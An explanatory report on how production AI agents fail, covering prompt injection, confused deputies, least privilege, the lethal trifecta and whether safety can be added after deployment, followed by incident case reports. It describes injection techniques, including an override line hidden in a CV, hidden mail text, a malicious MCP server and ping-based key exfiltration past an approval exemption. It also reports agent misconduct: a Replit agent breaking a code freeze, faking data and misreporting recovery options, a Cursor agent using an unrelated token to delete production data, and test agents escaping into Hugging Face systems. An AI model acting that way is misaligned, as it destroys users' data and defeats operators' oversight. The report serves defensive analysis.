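# Security failures of AI agents in production, and whether safety can be added after deployment

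## AI agents in production and how they can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. An agent can change things, whereas a chatbot only returns text to its user. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists coding agents that run commands on a computer, personal assistants that send and delete mail, browser agents that fill in web forms and wallet agents that sign cryptocurrency transfers. A production agent works with live systems, real data or real customers.

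Agent security concerns the harm that AI agents can do, either because someone manipulated them or because they made a mistake during ordinary work. A common engineering argument is that a company has to build protection against this harm into an agent's design and cannot add it after deployment. Judging this argument requires knowing how an agent works and which parts of it a company can change later.

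### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program first assembles a prompt, which is the text the model processes. The prompt contains standing instructions from the operator (the company that builds or runs the agent), a list of the available tools with their descriptions, and the user's request. The model then produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, for example to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run tools itself, so the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final message. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

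A user might ask an assistant with access to their mail and calendar to check whether a supplier has replied about Thursday's delivery and to put the new time in the calendar. The model generates a request to search the mail for the supplier's name. The program runs the search with an access token, a string of characters that proves to the mail service that the program may act for this user, and adds the list of matching messages to the prompt. The model then generates a request for the newest message, and the program adds its text, in which the supplier writes that the driver will come at three instead of ten. The model generates a request for a calendar entry at three o'clock on Thursday. The calendar service checks the token and creates the entry. The model then produces a short confirmation for the user, and the loop ends.

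All of this text has to fit into the context window, the maximum amount that a model can process in one call, counting both input and output. When a long task fills the window, Codex compacts the conversation by replacing the history with a shorter version. Compaction can drop important information. Wang and colleagues describe an assistant running on OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent, whose user had told it only to suggest email deletions. The assistant compacted its context, lost that instruction and deleted more than 200 emails. Many agents also have a memory, a store outside the window that keeps notes for later sessions.

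### What a decision can do

The model picks the next step, but the agent's credentials and tools limit what that step can do. An agent's authority is everything its credentials and tools allow it to do, whether or not anyone asked for it. The delivery task required reading one supplier's mail and adding one calendar entry. If the token also lets the assistant read every message, send mail in the user's name and empty the mailbox, its authority includes those actions too, and a wrong choice by the model could lead to any of them. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, cybersecurity agencies from five countries warn that the privileges an organisation gives its agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce".

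Agents also differ in how far they go before a person looks at the work. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports about agents, uses four levels: assistant, approval-gated copilot, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous. An approval-gated copilot stops for explicit confirmation before a consequential action. A semi-autonomous agent takes several such actions in a row within a task a user has delegated to it. One fully autonomous agent in the catalogue was a bot that kept selecting and publishing posts in response to incoming text, with nobody checking them first. Kumar and colleagues assign the level based on what the agent did in the event, not how its maker advertises it.

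### Prompt injection and confused deputies

Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that neither its user nor its operator wrote or checked, such as incoming mail or a web page. Prompt injection is text in untrusted content that the model follows as if it were an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system whose model scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The line may work because current models cannot reliably separate instructions from data.

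The mail assistant is vulnerable to the same trick. Suppose the supplier's message contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the model follows it, it outputs a request to send the mail, and the program carries out that request with the user's valid token. The mail service receives an ordinary request from an authorised program.

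Computer scientists had a name for this situation long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that is led to use its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from the engineer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells the story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, could write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the compiler's directory, and one day a user named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the records because the compiler had permission to write there.

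Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not keep them apart. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives a modern example. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow this, although the employee could not have done so directly. A confused deputy can therefore arise without prompt injection, though prompt injection is a particularly easy way to produce one when an agent reads mail from anyone.

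### Least privilege and borrowed tools

The classic remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. In their 1975 survey, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder favored it mainly because it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", and secondarily because of deliberate misuse. One everyday violation in the agencies' guidance is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

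For the delivery task, least privilege would mean a token that can read email and create calendar entries but cannot send email. If the model followed the injected request for the invoices, the mail service would refuse to send them. An attacker would have to extract the invoice details another way, perhaps by having the assistant put them in a calendar invitation to an outside guest. Least privilege therefore reduces the possible harms, but how much remains depends on what access the task needs.

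Tools from other parties make it harder to see everything an agent has the authority to do. Many agents load such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to any agent connected to it. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), gives the example of a travel assistant that responds to one short request by finding the nearest international airport, looking up visa rules, recommending flights and compiling an itinerary, using a different tool for each step.

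Every connected server gives the agent new abilities, along with tool descriptions that the model reads, and a hostile description can work as a prompt injection. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious server to an agent that already had a trusted WhatsApp tool. The malicious server's descriptions got the agent to hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to the harmful one after its second use, so a check at installation would have missed it. Trusted servers can cause trouble too. Users give the GitHub server blanket access, so a compromised tool could read private code and write it into a public repository.

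The maker of an agent may also protect the tools it builds but not those from outside sources. Codex runs its built-in command tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to supply their own protection.

### Kinds of harm

Saltzer and Schroeder used three categories of security violation already familiar to specialists: the release of information, its modification, and the denial of its use to people entitled to it. They called such an event unauthorised if it went against the wishes of the person who controls the information, and noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user. That definition suits agents well, because an agent that wipes a database usually does so with a valid credential.

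A slightly longer list is more useful for agents. Data loss means deleting or destroying information, as when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that removed the production systems of the website DataTalks.Club. Data disclosure means exposing information to people who should not see it. For example, coding agents have pushed internal screenshots to public code repositories under employees' accounts. Unauthorised changes, such as edited contract terms or a new access rule, leave the system running but wrong. Spending and transfers move money or other assets, and Wang and colleagues include a wallet agent that gave away tokens worth $441,000. Intrusion means entering someone else's systems. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their test environment and into internal systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

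One event can belong to several of these categories. The agents at Hugging Face intruded, and they also reached internal datasets and service credentials.

### Realized harm and the presence of an attacker

Reports of agent failures mix events that hurt someone with exploits that researchers only showed to be possible. Kumar and colleagues classify a failure as realized harm if a real party suffered a real consequence, and as demonstrated capability otherwise. Realized harm occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the company SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues list this exploit, called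 EchoLeak, as demonstrated capability because they found no documented harm to a customer.

The registry classifies cases by their consequences, so research can count as realized harm. It includes one research demonstration in that category because the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not consented.

Agent failures also differ in whether anybody was trying to misuse the agent. EchoLeak needs an attacker to write the email, but the Replit deletion was a no-attacker incident. According to the report, it happened because development work and the live site shared a database. That shared database was a hazard, meaning a feature of the environment that turns an ordinary action into a harmful one. The mail assistant could also meet a hazard. If the user asks it to clear out old delivery messages and the folder holds the only copies of signed receipts, a competent-looking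 clean-up destroys them.

Most publicly reported prompt injections are demonstrations by researchers, while 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined had no attacker. Some attacks do cause harm, though, and some failures without an attacker are only near misses. Such collections depend on what people choose to publish, so the proportion does not measure how often agents fail. It still matters for defence, because a filter that looks for injected instructions cannot catch incidents that involve none.

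### Three meanings of adding safety after deployment

"Adding safety after deployment" can mean putting a layer around an unchanged agent, changing the agent's authority or architecture after launch, or undoing harm that has already happened. Evidence against one of these often doesn't apply to the others. Hardy's compiler is a convenient example of all three because it doesn't depend on AI.

Tymshare could have made the compiler check file names and refuse to write to the billing file. Hardy considered this but rejected it because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have had to update the check whenever a new file was added. For agents, an added layer is a safeguard that surrounds the finished program without changing its authority, so the agent keeps all its credentials. Typical examples are a filter that scans incoming text for suspicious phrases, a rule in the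 prompt, and the warnings that Wang and colleagues tested, which follow each tool output and name the hazard. Protection depends on the layer identifying the danger and, for a rule or a warning, on the model following it.

Tymshare eventually changed the compiler so that, each time it opened a file, it could specify whether it was acting on its own authority or the user's. A request to overwrite the billing file on the user's authority would then fail. Engineers made this change to a system already in service, and it fixed the immediate problem. But it was awkward, because some applications soon needed more than two authorities and the modifications spread to other parts of the system.

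The equivalent for an agent is an architectural control, a limit outside the model on what the agent can reach or do. A company can replace a credential for the live database with one that opens only a test copy. It can also add a tool-layer check, which is code that permits or blocks each tool call based on, for instance, a list of allowed recipients or a spending cap. David C relays a rule for placing these limits, which is that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, the mail assistant would lose its sending tool whenever a stranger's message was in the prompt.

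User confirmation can be an added layer or a change to the agent's authority, depending on how it is implemented. An operator's instruction in the prompt to ask before deleting anything is an added layer, whereas code that blocks every deletion until the user presses a button changes the agent's authority, because the agent can no longer delete on its own. Replit's agent had only the weaker kind, an instruction. Its user had told it many times to change nothing without permission, but it had production credentials throughout.

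Some warnings about late fixes apply only to added layers. The NSA cautions against treating the risks of MCP systems as isolated problems that a patch at the interface can fix, and calls for reworking the whole lifecycle, from protocol design to long-term monitoring. This is a reason to distrust a filter placed in front of an agent, but it leaves open whether a company can do the deeper rework on an agent that customers already use, and at what cost.

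Improving a filter or narrowing a credential does not undo harm that has already happened. At Tymshare, the later change to the compiler did not restore the lost billing information. How much can be repaired depends on the kind of harm. A deleted database can be restored from a backup, provided that one exists and the agent could not delete it too. An unwanted calendar entry is easy to remove, but a cryptocurrency transfer generally stands unless the recipient returns the money. Disclosure is harder still to repair. A hospital cannot replace its patients' medical histories after a leak, for example, but some leaked information can be made worthless. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a stolen military plan, which its owners can replace if they know it has leaked. Access keys can also be replaced. In one case listed by Kumar and colleagues, 11,908 credentials turned out to be valid,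 and the affected vendors replaced or revoked keys.

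## The argument for designing security in, and the objection to it

The claim that a company has to design security into an agent, and cannot add it later, rests on five premises:

1. A language model reads instructions and data as one stream of text, so nobody can close off prompt injection the way programmers closed off an older attack called SQL injection.
2. A safeguard that works only most of the time fails when attempts repeat.
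3. An agent's authority limits the damage it can do, and its designers choose that authority.
4. Nobody can undo some of the actions an agent takes.
5. Safety belongs to the whole system, so sound components can combine badly.

Computer scientists and safety engineers argued for most of these long before language models existed. The main objection is that attackers invent new techniques after a product is released, so some of its security always has to be added later.

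### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types SQL into an ordinary field on a website, such as a search box, and the database runs it because the website pasted the text into a command. Parameterised queries solve this problem by having the programmer send the database a command with a blank in it and supply the visitor's text separately. The database never interprets whatever fills the blank as an instruction.

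In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both have the same underlying problem. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a similar fix. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, and it processes the operator's instructions and a stranger's email in the same way. Developers can scan for injections, train a model to prioritize its instructions, or mark which parts of a prompt are data. In David C's view, all of these methods try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

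David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could repair Hardy's compiler because a programmer could specify, for each file it opened, whose authority it was using. Nobody can specify this inside a model, because it works out what to do from text that mixes instructions with data. He therefore advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

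Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the word "delete" gets the same vector whether the user or a stranger wrote it. Suppose that an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely, the observer's lowest possible error rate is

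½ × (1 − TV)

where TV is the total variation distance between the two sets of representations. It is 0 if they have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the ideal observer is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues combine this with the fact that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on tool calls, and with the fact that finite training cannot cover every way of encoding a message. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

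The theorem is narrower than it sounds. Real models also use position and context, and for these richer representations Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. The theorem rules out a perfect guarantee but not a very low failure rate. Most importantly, it does not cover systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves limits for one class of filters wrapped around a model, and its proof does not cover architectural changes or human review either.

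The practical evidence is consistent with the weaker version of the premise. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters and labels as useful but not a hard security boundary. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) finds that defence studies show partial risk reduction but no general solution.

Even perfect separation would leave some attacks possible. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues informally that an attacker can supply a false claim that, if true, would make a harmful action appropriate. For example, an email might tell the mail assistant that the supplier has changed its bank account. The email contains no hidden command, and the agent may have no way to tell a real change from a fake one. A fixed rule that blocks every such message will also block some genuine ones.

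### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter misses a fraction p of injection attempts, and an attacker makes n of them. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, the filter stops them all with probability (1 − p)^n. At least one gets through with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

The chance that a filter that stops 99% of attempts will stop 500 in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.0066, so at least one gets through with probability 99.3%. After 69 attempts, the attacker has a better than even chance of having got through. To keep the risk over 500 attempts down to 1%, the filter could miss only about one in 50,000. Willison says that sellers of protective filters often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. At that rate, the attacker has a better than even chance after 14 attempts.

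Real attempts are not independent, however. If a filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, resending a blocked email gains nothing. But an attacker who learns from failures can do much better than the formula suggests. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that if a model separates instructions from data only with some probability, an attacker can run an optimiser, a program that searches for wordings that break the defence. The 99% is also an average over attacks that a tester chose, while a real attacker looks for the remaining 1% and can reuse whatever works.

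Some of the omitted factors help the defender. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so an operator who watches for failed tool calls may catch them early. An attack that gets past the filter can also still fail if the model ignores the injected instruction or the agent lacks the authority to carry it out.

Adding a second filter helps less than multiplying the miss rates would imply. Two independent filters that each stop 99% of attempts would together miss one in 10,000, which brings the risk of at least one success over 500 attempts down to 4.9%. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes the same calculation in nuclear power, where engineers estimate a very low probability of an accident by assuming that barriers built on different physical principles fail independently. She warns that replacing physical devices with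 software invalidates this assumption. Two filters that use similar language models may well miss the same wordings, whereas a filter and a credential that doesn't permit sending mail fail for different reasons.

The arithmetic also applies when there is no attacker. If a company's agents pick the wrong target in one out of 10,000 deletions on average and perform 10,000 deletions, the chance of at least one mistake is about 63%, assuming the mistakes are independent. But wrong deletions may cluster around a hazard such as a shared database, which makes the total harder to predict.

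### Authority as the limit on damage

If a safeguard will eventually fail, the damage depends on what the agent can do at that moment. David C advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

The idea behind this advice comes from the shared computers of the 1970s. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the conclusions of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine. The panel assumed that one of the legitimate users was hostile and could run any program. It proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every request by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough to test completely. One commercial operating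 system of the time, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was too large to meet the last requirement.

Anderson wrote that if a system's original design lacks security, there is "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit". Designers had planned for accidents in a friendly environment, and patches could not make up for missing principles. Teams that tried to break into systems had succeeded every time. Even a failed attempt would have been little proof of security, since the team might have missed a flaw.

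In the same study, however, the panel thought that an existing computer could safely run a query system, in which users could look up records but not write programs. The query system would have to check every access to the database, the machine could do nothing else, and trustworthy people would have to build and maintain the underlying software. So even in 1972, the case against retrofitting applied mainly to systems that kept their full range of uses.

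Saltzer and Schroeder turned this approach into principles in 1975. Under fail-safe defaults, a program has no access unless someone has granted it, so a mistake in the rules tends to block legitimate work, which people notice quickly. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Separation of privilege requires two keys for a sensitive action, so that no single accident or deception can trigger it. An agent that can prepare a payment but needs a person's credential to send it follows this principle.

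*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies these ideas to agents. It treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and places a reference monitor between the model and its tools. It maps eleven real attacks on agents to the principles they violated. All eleven involved a failure to control information flow, and the authors mark six as violations of least privilege. They chose the attacks as representative examples, so the figures show that the old principles apply to agent failures, but not how common each kind of failure is.

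An agent's authority can change after release, which weakens the premise that designers choose it once, beforehand. Hardy stressed that the code for the compiler's debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler permission to write in its own directory, and finding the problem then would have meant examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Agents change in the same way whenever a user connects another MCP server. A good initial design can therefore become unsafe, but a company can also remove authority long after launch.

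### Actions that nobody can undo

Learning from failure works if the first failure is tolerable. Leveson calls the usual method "fly-fix-fly". Engineers investigate an accident, change the design to prevent a repeat, and eventually write the lesson into standards. She credits this method with much of the success of commercial aviation, where designs change slowly and past accidents remain a good guide to future ones.

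Waiting for accidents before fixing hazards worked badly for early American ballistic missiles. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one silo, the lift's counterweights could raise a fuelled missile for launch but could not hold it on the way back down. Investigators found so many deficiencies that the Air Force retired the whole system instead of paying for the changes. For nuclear weapons, the defence department judged it unacceptable to wait for a first accident, and it adopted methods for finding hazards in advance.

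Agents resemble both industries. A maker can learn from a complaint about a wrong calendar entry, but even the first mistaken cryptocurrency transfer or leak of medical records may be irreversible. The premise therefore supports strict limits, set before release, on actions that may be irreversible, but it has little bearing on other actions. Agents also change faster than airliners, so an operator may replace the model or add tools before people have learned much from the previous version.

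### Sound components, unsafe combinations

System safety, the approach that grew out of those missile programmes, treats safety as a property of a whole system. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* illustrates this with the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs during descent, they produced a spurious signal, as engineers expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

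An agent can fail even when each of its tools has been tested separately. For example, a tool that reads private files and a tool that fetches web pages may each be safe alone, but together they allow instructions in a web page to control what happens to the files. Testing each tool more thoroughly on its own would not reveal this problem.

Leveson concludes that engineers should build safety in from the earliest stage. She cites a 1980 estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions affecting safety are made early in a project, and says that adding protective equipment to a finished design usually costs more and works less well. This is good evidence for chemical plants and missiles, where a late change can mean rebuilding hardware, but it applies less well to agents, because an administrator can sometimes replace a credential in minutes. Other changes, such as separating a test database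 from the live one, may affect many programs and be closer to rebuilding hardware.

### The lethal trifecta as a design test

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction in the content to have the agent collect the data and send it to the attacker. An agent that lacks any one of them cannot complete this theft.

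Email tools can supply the whole combination, as the mail assistant does: its inbox holds private correspondence, anyone can write to it, and the assistant can send replies. A designer could break this combination by giving the assistant a separate mailbox that contains only delivery notices, admitting only messages that a colleague has checked, or removing the assistant's ability to send data out. Disabling the send button is not enough to remove that ability. Willison warns that web requests, images loaded from an outside server and links the user clicks can all carry stolen data.

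The test has to cover the assembled agent, because a company may release a safe mail reader and a user may then connect a browser that completes the trifecta. Willison advises such users to avoid the combination, since a vendor cannot protect a mix of tools it did not assemble. He also observes that vendors have usually dealt with reported attacks by closing the outside channel. That fix reduces the agent's authority after release, so his argument for the test also gives some support to repairs made after release.

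The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that reads hostile text and can delete files is dangerous even if it cannot send anything out. The Replit agent did not need hostile text or an outside channel to delete SaaStr's database. A designer who relied on the trifecta alone would miss most of the incidents without an attacker that Wang and colleagues examined.

### Grossman's objection

In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, an April article on the blog of the security company Root Evidence, Grossman (2026) accepts that secure design is reasonable advice but denies that it can be enough. He rejects the assumption that a weakness that appears later must mean somebody cut corners, because designers cannot defend against an attack technique that does not yet exist or that nobody has recognised, however much time and money they have.

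His evidence is the history of software. He lists SQL injection, buffer overflows, cross-site scripting (planting code in a web page that other visitors' browsers then run) and many other attack techniques that nobody anticipated when engineers created the underlying technology. Researchers still find flaws in encryption algorithms years after experts approved them. Attackers often discovered a technique only after the technology was in wide use, and they needed only one that worked because they could reuse it everywhere.

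Grossman expects the same for AI. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack it, so developers will build guardrails and restrict access partly by guesswork, and many guesses will be wrong. Deployment, research and breaches will show which weaknesses cause losses. He thinks only a breakthrough comparable to solving the halting problem would change this. Solving it would require a general method for determining whether a program will ever stop, which mathematicians have proved impossible.

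He also argues that a company that spends its budget on theoretical risks has less left for the ones that cause real losses. Banks, he says, solved robbery by making it not worth the risk, rather than by turning every branch into a fortress. For AI, he recommends concentrating on the places where a system can act, reach sensitive data or trigger other systems. He says companies should monitor and tightly constrain those places, and respond faster than before.

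The history supports Grossman only in part. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into an area of memory than it can hold, which can let an attacker replace neighbouring memory with their own code. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Buffer Overflows and History* (2008) quotes a description of this kind of attack from Anderson's 1972 study. The blog suggests that compilers and operating systems gained a range of defences only after a later writer, Aleph One, discussed the technique openly. Pant and colleagues date one of those defences to 1998, and they date a processor feature that stops data from running as code to 2003. Ignorance does not explain the whole delay, because experts had described the problem decades earlier. Yet the defences did come long after the vulnerable systems, as Grossman says, and many of them changed how computers run programs rather than just filtering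 suspicious input. Similarly, according to David C, it took a decade of compromises before better defaults made SQL injection rare in websites.

### Limits that need no forecast

Defenders of secure design can reply that some protections work without knowledge of the attack. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every reason a ship might sink. Similarly, an agent whose credential does not allow it to send mail cannot email the invoices to anyone, whether the cause is hidden text, an attack technique invented next year or the model's own mistake.

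This reply answers the claim that designers must know an attack before they can protect against it. It also brings the two sides closer, since Grossman himself recommends constraining the paths through which an agent acts. They still disagree about how much a company should restrict before it has seen any losses, and how well it can choose the restrictions.

Choosing permissions is hard because agents do not have fixed tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares agents with Android apps. An app usually does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs for the user to approve at installation. An agent receives a new task in ordinary language each time and may discover further steps while working. Permissions that cover every possible task are too broad, but setting permissions for a single task requires translating the user's request into exact rules.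 If a language model does the translation, any mistakes it makes end up in the rules.

Permitted actions can also have unexpected uses. The same paper describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file directed Claude Code to read secret keys and then run ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Before contacting a computer by name, ping looks up its address, and the attack hid the keys in that lookup. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its makers had exempted ping. In this case, setting the limit correctly required some forecast of the attack, because they would have needed to know that ping could carry data. A stricter rule that blocked all network traffic to unknown destinations would have worked without that forecast, but it would also have blocked some useful work.

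The enforcement code can have flaws of its own. Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that even systems built with security as an important objective contained errors that let users get around the restrictions. Practitioners have also followed their principles unevenly. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of information security, while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

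Limits also don't prevent harm that an agent can do within its legitimate authority. An assistant that has to pay suppliers can pay a forged invoice below its spending cap. The company can lower the cap or require approval for each payment, but then the agent does less of the work. The privilege rule for strangers' messages, which David C relays, has the same drawback. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

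The lifeboat argument is about what kind of protection to use and does not settle when to install it. A shipowner can add lifeboats to a ship already in service if there is room on deck. Similarly, an operator can reduce the access a credential gives after launch, unless customers have come to depend on that access.

### What each side predicts

If the case for designing security in is right, the worst harm should come from agents with more authority than their tasks needed, and investigators should find familiar faults such as a live credential in a test environment. Filters and prompt rules around an unchanged agent should keep failing, especially when attackers adapt to them. Limits on authority should reduce accidents as well as attacks. David C also warns that a wave of breaches like the one that followed SQL injection may come if developers embed AI in most applications without planning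 for prompt injection.

If Grossman is right, important losses will come through routes that careful designers did not anticipate, and even well-designed agents will need security changes after release. Many of the risks that experts warned about should cause little real loss. Grossman also expects the companies that adapt fastest to be the most successful, so their repairs should work well enough to matter.

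A record full of old, avoidable mistakes would weaken his explanation for why security comes late, but it would not prove that security added late fails. Proving that would require cases in which companies reduced an agent's authority after release and the same kind of harm continued, or in which the change cost so much that they had to withdraw the agent. A repair that keeps working for years would count against the claim that nobody can add safety after deployment, even if the company could have made the same change before launch.

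## Case reports: agents that deleted or changed live data

Six incidents from 2025 and 2026 offer a first check on these predictions. Each has a public account from the victim, the user, the vendor or the hosting company, and none involved an attacker. Press reports disagree on several details. Statements from people who could see the affected system settle some of these disagreements, though several of these people had a product or reputation to defend.

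### Replit and SaaStr

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application on Replit, where users describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes, tests and publishes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) follows the project through his posts. He had a prototype within hours, but by 18 July he was complaining that the agent hid bugs by making up data and reports.

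Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, and SaaStr says the agent received eleven warnings in capital letters. The freeze existed only in those messages. SaaStr admits its team had not realised that Replit applications at the time used the same database for development and live use.

The agent wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It first told Lemkin that the database appeared empty, although the system had worked when he last logged in. According to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*, it then said it had "panicked" and run `npm run db:push` without his permission. A command with this name usually changes a database's structure to match the program's code, which can destroy existing data. In SaaStr's account, the agent ran the command after its queries came back empty, so it is unclear why a full database returned nothing before the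 deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July he tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already said rollback covered database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. TechTarget reports that he also said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". SaaStr calls the agent's statement deception, but it could equally have been a guess about a feature the agent had no information on.

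heise online's *Artificial intelligence* puts the lasting loss at about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time Lemkin had spent building before the deletion, so the two may have become mixed up. The agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people, which Lemkin described as a separate error. When he resumed work and tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds.

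### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder described an incident on Friday 24 April 2026 in a post the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway.

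The agent searched for a credential that would let it do so and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control the service. The request deleted the volume holding the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds. The agent said afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume.

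Crane and his host, Railway, agree that the token he had created to add and remove web domains could do far more than that. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account. They disagree about whether Crane could have used a more limited token. Crane says that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment, but concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious.

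Crane's complaint still partly holds after this reply. The narrower tokens on Abdelwahab's list restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. Only the separate login system for outside applications offers permissions for particular actions, so a token limited to production, where the customer's domains were, might still have been able to delete the production volume.

Railway's web dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but its API made them immediately. The company removed this difference after the incident.

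The deletion also removed the database's backups. Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything.

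Railway later recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab. Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case a data centre fails, and he says the deletion only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Crane's post predates the recovery, so anyone who relies on it alone will mistake a disruption of a few days for a permanent loss of three months' data.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev's DataTalks.Club runs online courses, and its platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* is his hour-by-hour account.

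He was working with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure according to a written description. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists the real servers and databases it manages. Claude Code had advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. Grigorev put them in one setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then took four steps:

1. The state file was still on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as absent and began building everything again.
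2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied his old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he did not notice.
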